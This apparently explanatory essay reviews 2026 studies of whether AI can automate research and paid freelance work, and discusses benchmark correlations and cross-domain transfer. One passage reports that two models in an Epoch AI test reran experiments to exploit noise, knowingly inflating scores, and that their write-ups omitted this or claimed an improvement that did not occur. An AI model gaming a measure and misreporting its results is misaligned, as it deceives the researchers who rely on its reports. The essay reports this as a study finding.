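Everyone already knew these problems were worth solving, but in research, finding the right question is often the hard part. Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom cite, says that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, by a mathematician, gives the example of compressed sensing, which lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer scans. He believes current models would not have known to ask the questions that led to it. This is his opinion, but two groups tested AI on research in 2026.

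*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the results of a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. The human-designed method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, whose training data predated the paper, each received 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and a strong existing method to improve on. They had to think of ideas, implement them, run the experiments and write up the results, without internet access.

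GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method also made training much slower. Epoch AI lowered the figure to 15% to account for this, and most of the improvement seemed to come from earlier methods the model had access to. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up reported one. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until random variation gave a better score. Their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results, yet GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left out the reruns and Claude Fable 5's barely mentioned them.

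This only appears to contradict *ARC-AGI-3*'s claim. The models knew a great deal about machine learning and the task had a numerical score, but the score was not an exact check. Each measurement required an expensive training run and contained random noise, which the models exploited. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, and a model can't get a better result by resubmitting the same proof.

The results also depend on the ability to carry out an idea, not only on inventiveness. Newer models, which had probably read the paper in training, still did not match its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reimplementing the human method from memory, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results. Claude Fable 5 fell short even when the researchers gave it the paper's text. The test also used just one successful human paper, whereas many human research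 projects lead nowhere.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave agents less well-defined tasks. They asked researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers to write down the papers' main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them, and the researchers reviewed the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online.

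The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. Some of the agents' proposed directions impressed them, but the agents soon abandoned these on the basis of poor or artificial data. Neither agent changed its approach much after the first day, and both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When the agents reviewed their own drafts, they found many of the faults that the experts later found, but they added caveats instead of trying something else.

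Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting predictions of explosive AI progress, so they recruited collaborators with other views. Those collaborators disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had merely got stuck on an early idea. The harness may also have contributed to the problem, since it affects how an agent plans its time and keeps track of its ideas.

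### Paid projects

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced a much broader test in *Remote Labor Index*. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, product design, video animation, game development and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects where a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

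Clients wrote these briefs because they needed the work, not to test AI, so the projects leave some decisions to the worker, as real jobs do. An agent may have to interpret a sketch, choose suitable software and deliver several consistent files. Most of the projects also have no exact check. For example, no program can determine whether a client would accept an animation. Rapid progress on these projects is therefore evidence that models can succeed without the kind of check that *ARC-AGI-3* describes.

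The index doesn't control for how new the projects are. A floor plan for a particular flat has new measurements, but floor plans are common, and the professional who drew the original was probably doing a familiar job too. Since the index appeared, developers have known which kinds of work it includes and could have trained on thousands of similar jobs, even if they never saw the test projects. A single overall score also doesn't show whether the agent succeeded in every field or mainly in those with the most training material. A breakdown by field would help, particularly if it included some kinds of work new to the index.

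Good scores on general tests don't guarantee good work in a particular workplace. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index of general capabilities.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if there is a clear and reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier taken part in the study of the two unpublished papers, where they argued that progress on verifiable tasks, such as making AI systems run more efficiently, would not lead to broad automation of research.

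Such a gap could plausibly come from differences in training rather than from the nature of the tasks. In reinforcement learning, a company can automatically reward a model for each correct proof, millions of times over, but an expert may need several days to judge a research direction. If that explains the gap, the mathematical results don't show that a model could do equally well where nobody can provide such training.

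The opposing view is that the gap is real at any given moment but keeps shifting as models improve. Mathematical research once seemed to require a kind of creativity that models lacked. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied in the first half of 2026 failed to give up bad ideas. Claude Opus 4.7 had failed in the same way in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but by September newer models were playing those games efficiently. Owen and Bye also describe progress as exceptionally fast, despite the poor results in their test. Kirgis and colleagues accept that better training or a better harness might fix the failures they found.

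The Remote Labor Index supports the opposing view more strongly than the mathematics does, because its score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year on work that only people can judge. But judging a finished animation is much easier than judging whether a research question will be fruitful. Progress may depend on how quickly and easily someone can tell good work from bad, rather than on whether the check is exact.

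### The general factor

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in schoolchildren's marks in 1904 and proposed that one general ability explained it. To look for a general factor in AI, researchers calculate how strongly models' scores on each pair of benchmarks are correlated. They then find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Researchers often treat this sum, called the first principal component, as an estimate of a general factor.

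If there are k benchmarks and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the share of the variance it explains is

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With ten benchmarks, the share is 82% if the correlation is 0.8 and 10% if there is no correlation, because each benchmark then contributes only its own tenth.

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed two public leaderboards, with 1,232 and 88 models, and found that a single factor explained 85% of the variance. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that the first component explained nearly 80%. Both analyses predate today's reasoning models. Many models on public leaderboards are also adapted from the same few base models, so a thousand of them provide much less evidence than a thousand independent systems would.

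The figures are high, but shared investment in training could produce them without any general ability. Large supermarkets stock more kinds of cheese and more kinds of light bulb than small shops do. The two numbers are correlated because both depend on the size of the shop, even though stocking cheese doesn't help a shop sell light bulbs. Similarly, a company with a large budget can pay for more training data in both law and chemistry. Its model will then beat a cheaper one in both fields, even if nothing it learned about law helps it with chemistry.

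Researchers could try to remove the effect of the budget. Suppose scores in law and chemistry have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with the budget. The correlation that remains among models with equal budgets is

(0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ −0.05

So removing the effect of budget leaves almost nothing. But this doesn't show that there is no general ability, because a larger budget might have produced general ability, and the calculation would have removed that too. Correlations between scores can't show whether it did, or how a model would do on a task unlike any of the benchmarks. For example, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score on ordinary programming problems but very different scores in unfamiliar programming languages.

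### Leaving a field out of training

A better test is to leave one field out of training on purpose. Researchers start with one base model and train two copies, giving one of them practice in every field and the other practice in every field except, say, chemistry. They then test both copies, and the base model, on chemistry:

transfer = (score without chemistry training − base score) / (score with chemistry training − base score)

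If the base model scores 20% in chemistry, the copy without chemistry training 50% and the copy with it 80%, the transfer is 30/60, so half of the improvement came from practice in other fields. If the models had only learned each field separately, the transfer would be close to zero.

Two studies from 2025 came close to this design. Huan, Li and colleagues, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open models trained to reason, and found that most of the ones good at mathematics had gained little in other fields. They then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. With reinforcement learning, the improvement carried over well to other fields, but training the model to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other things. Transfer therefore depends on the training method as well as the subject matter.

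Cheng, Hao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared reinforcement learning across six fields. Models improved in mathematics, programming and science even when trained only in other fields, but they needed training in the field itself to improve much in logic puzzles, simulation or questions about tables. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining data, which includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science but much less of the other three.

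This fits *ARC-AGI-3*'s claim that a model's reasoning depends on its knowledge of the field. The test's main weakness is that the researchers left fields out of the later training but not out of pretraining, so part of the apparent transfer may have been practice that brought out what the model already knew. To leave chemistry out completely, they would have to remove it from trillions of words of text, including texts on other subjects, such as cookery books and detective novels, and pretrain a new model.

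The models in both studies were also small by current standards. No company seems to have published a comparable experiment on a frontier model. A company could run one without repeating the pretraining, by leaving a field out of the reinforcement learning stage, but it would have to pay for a second version of that stage and would end up with a model that was worse at something its customers want.
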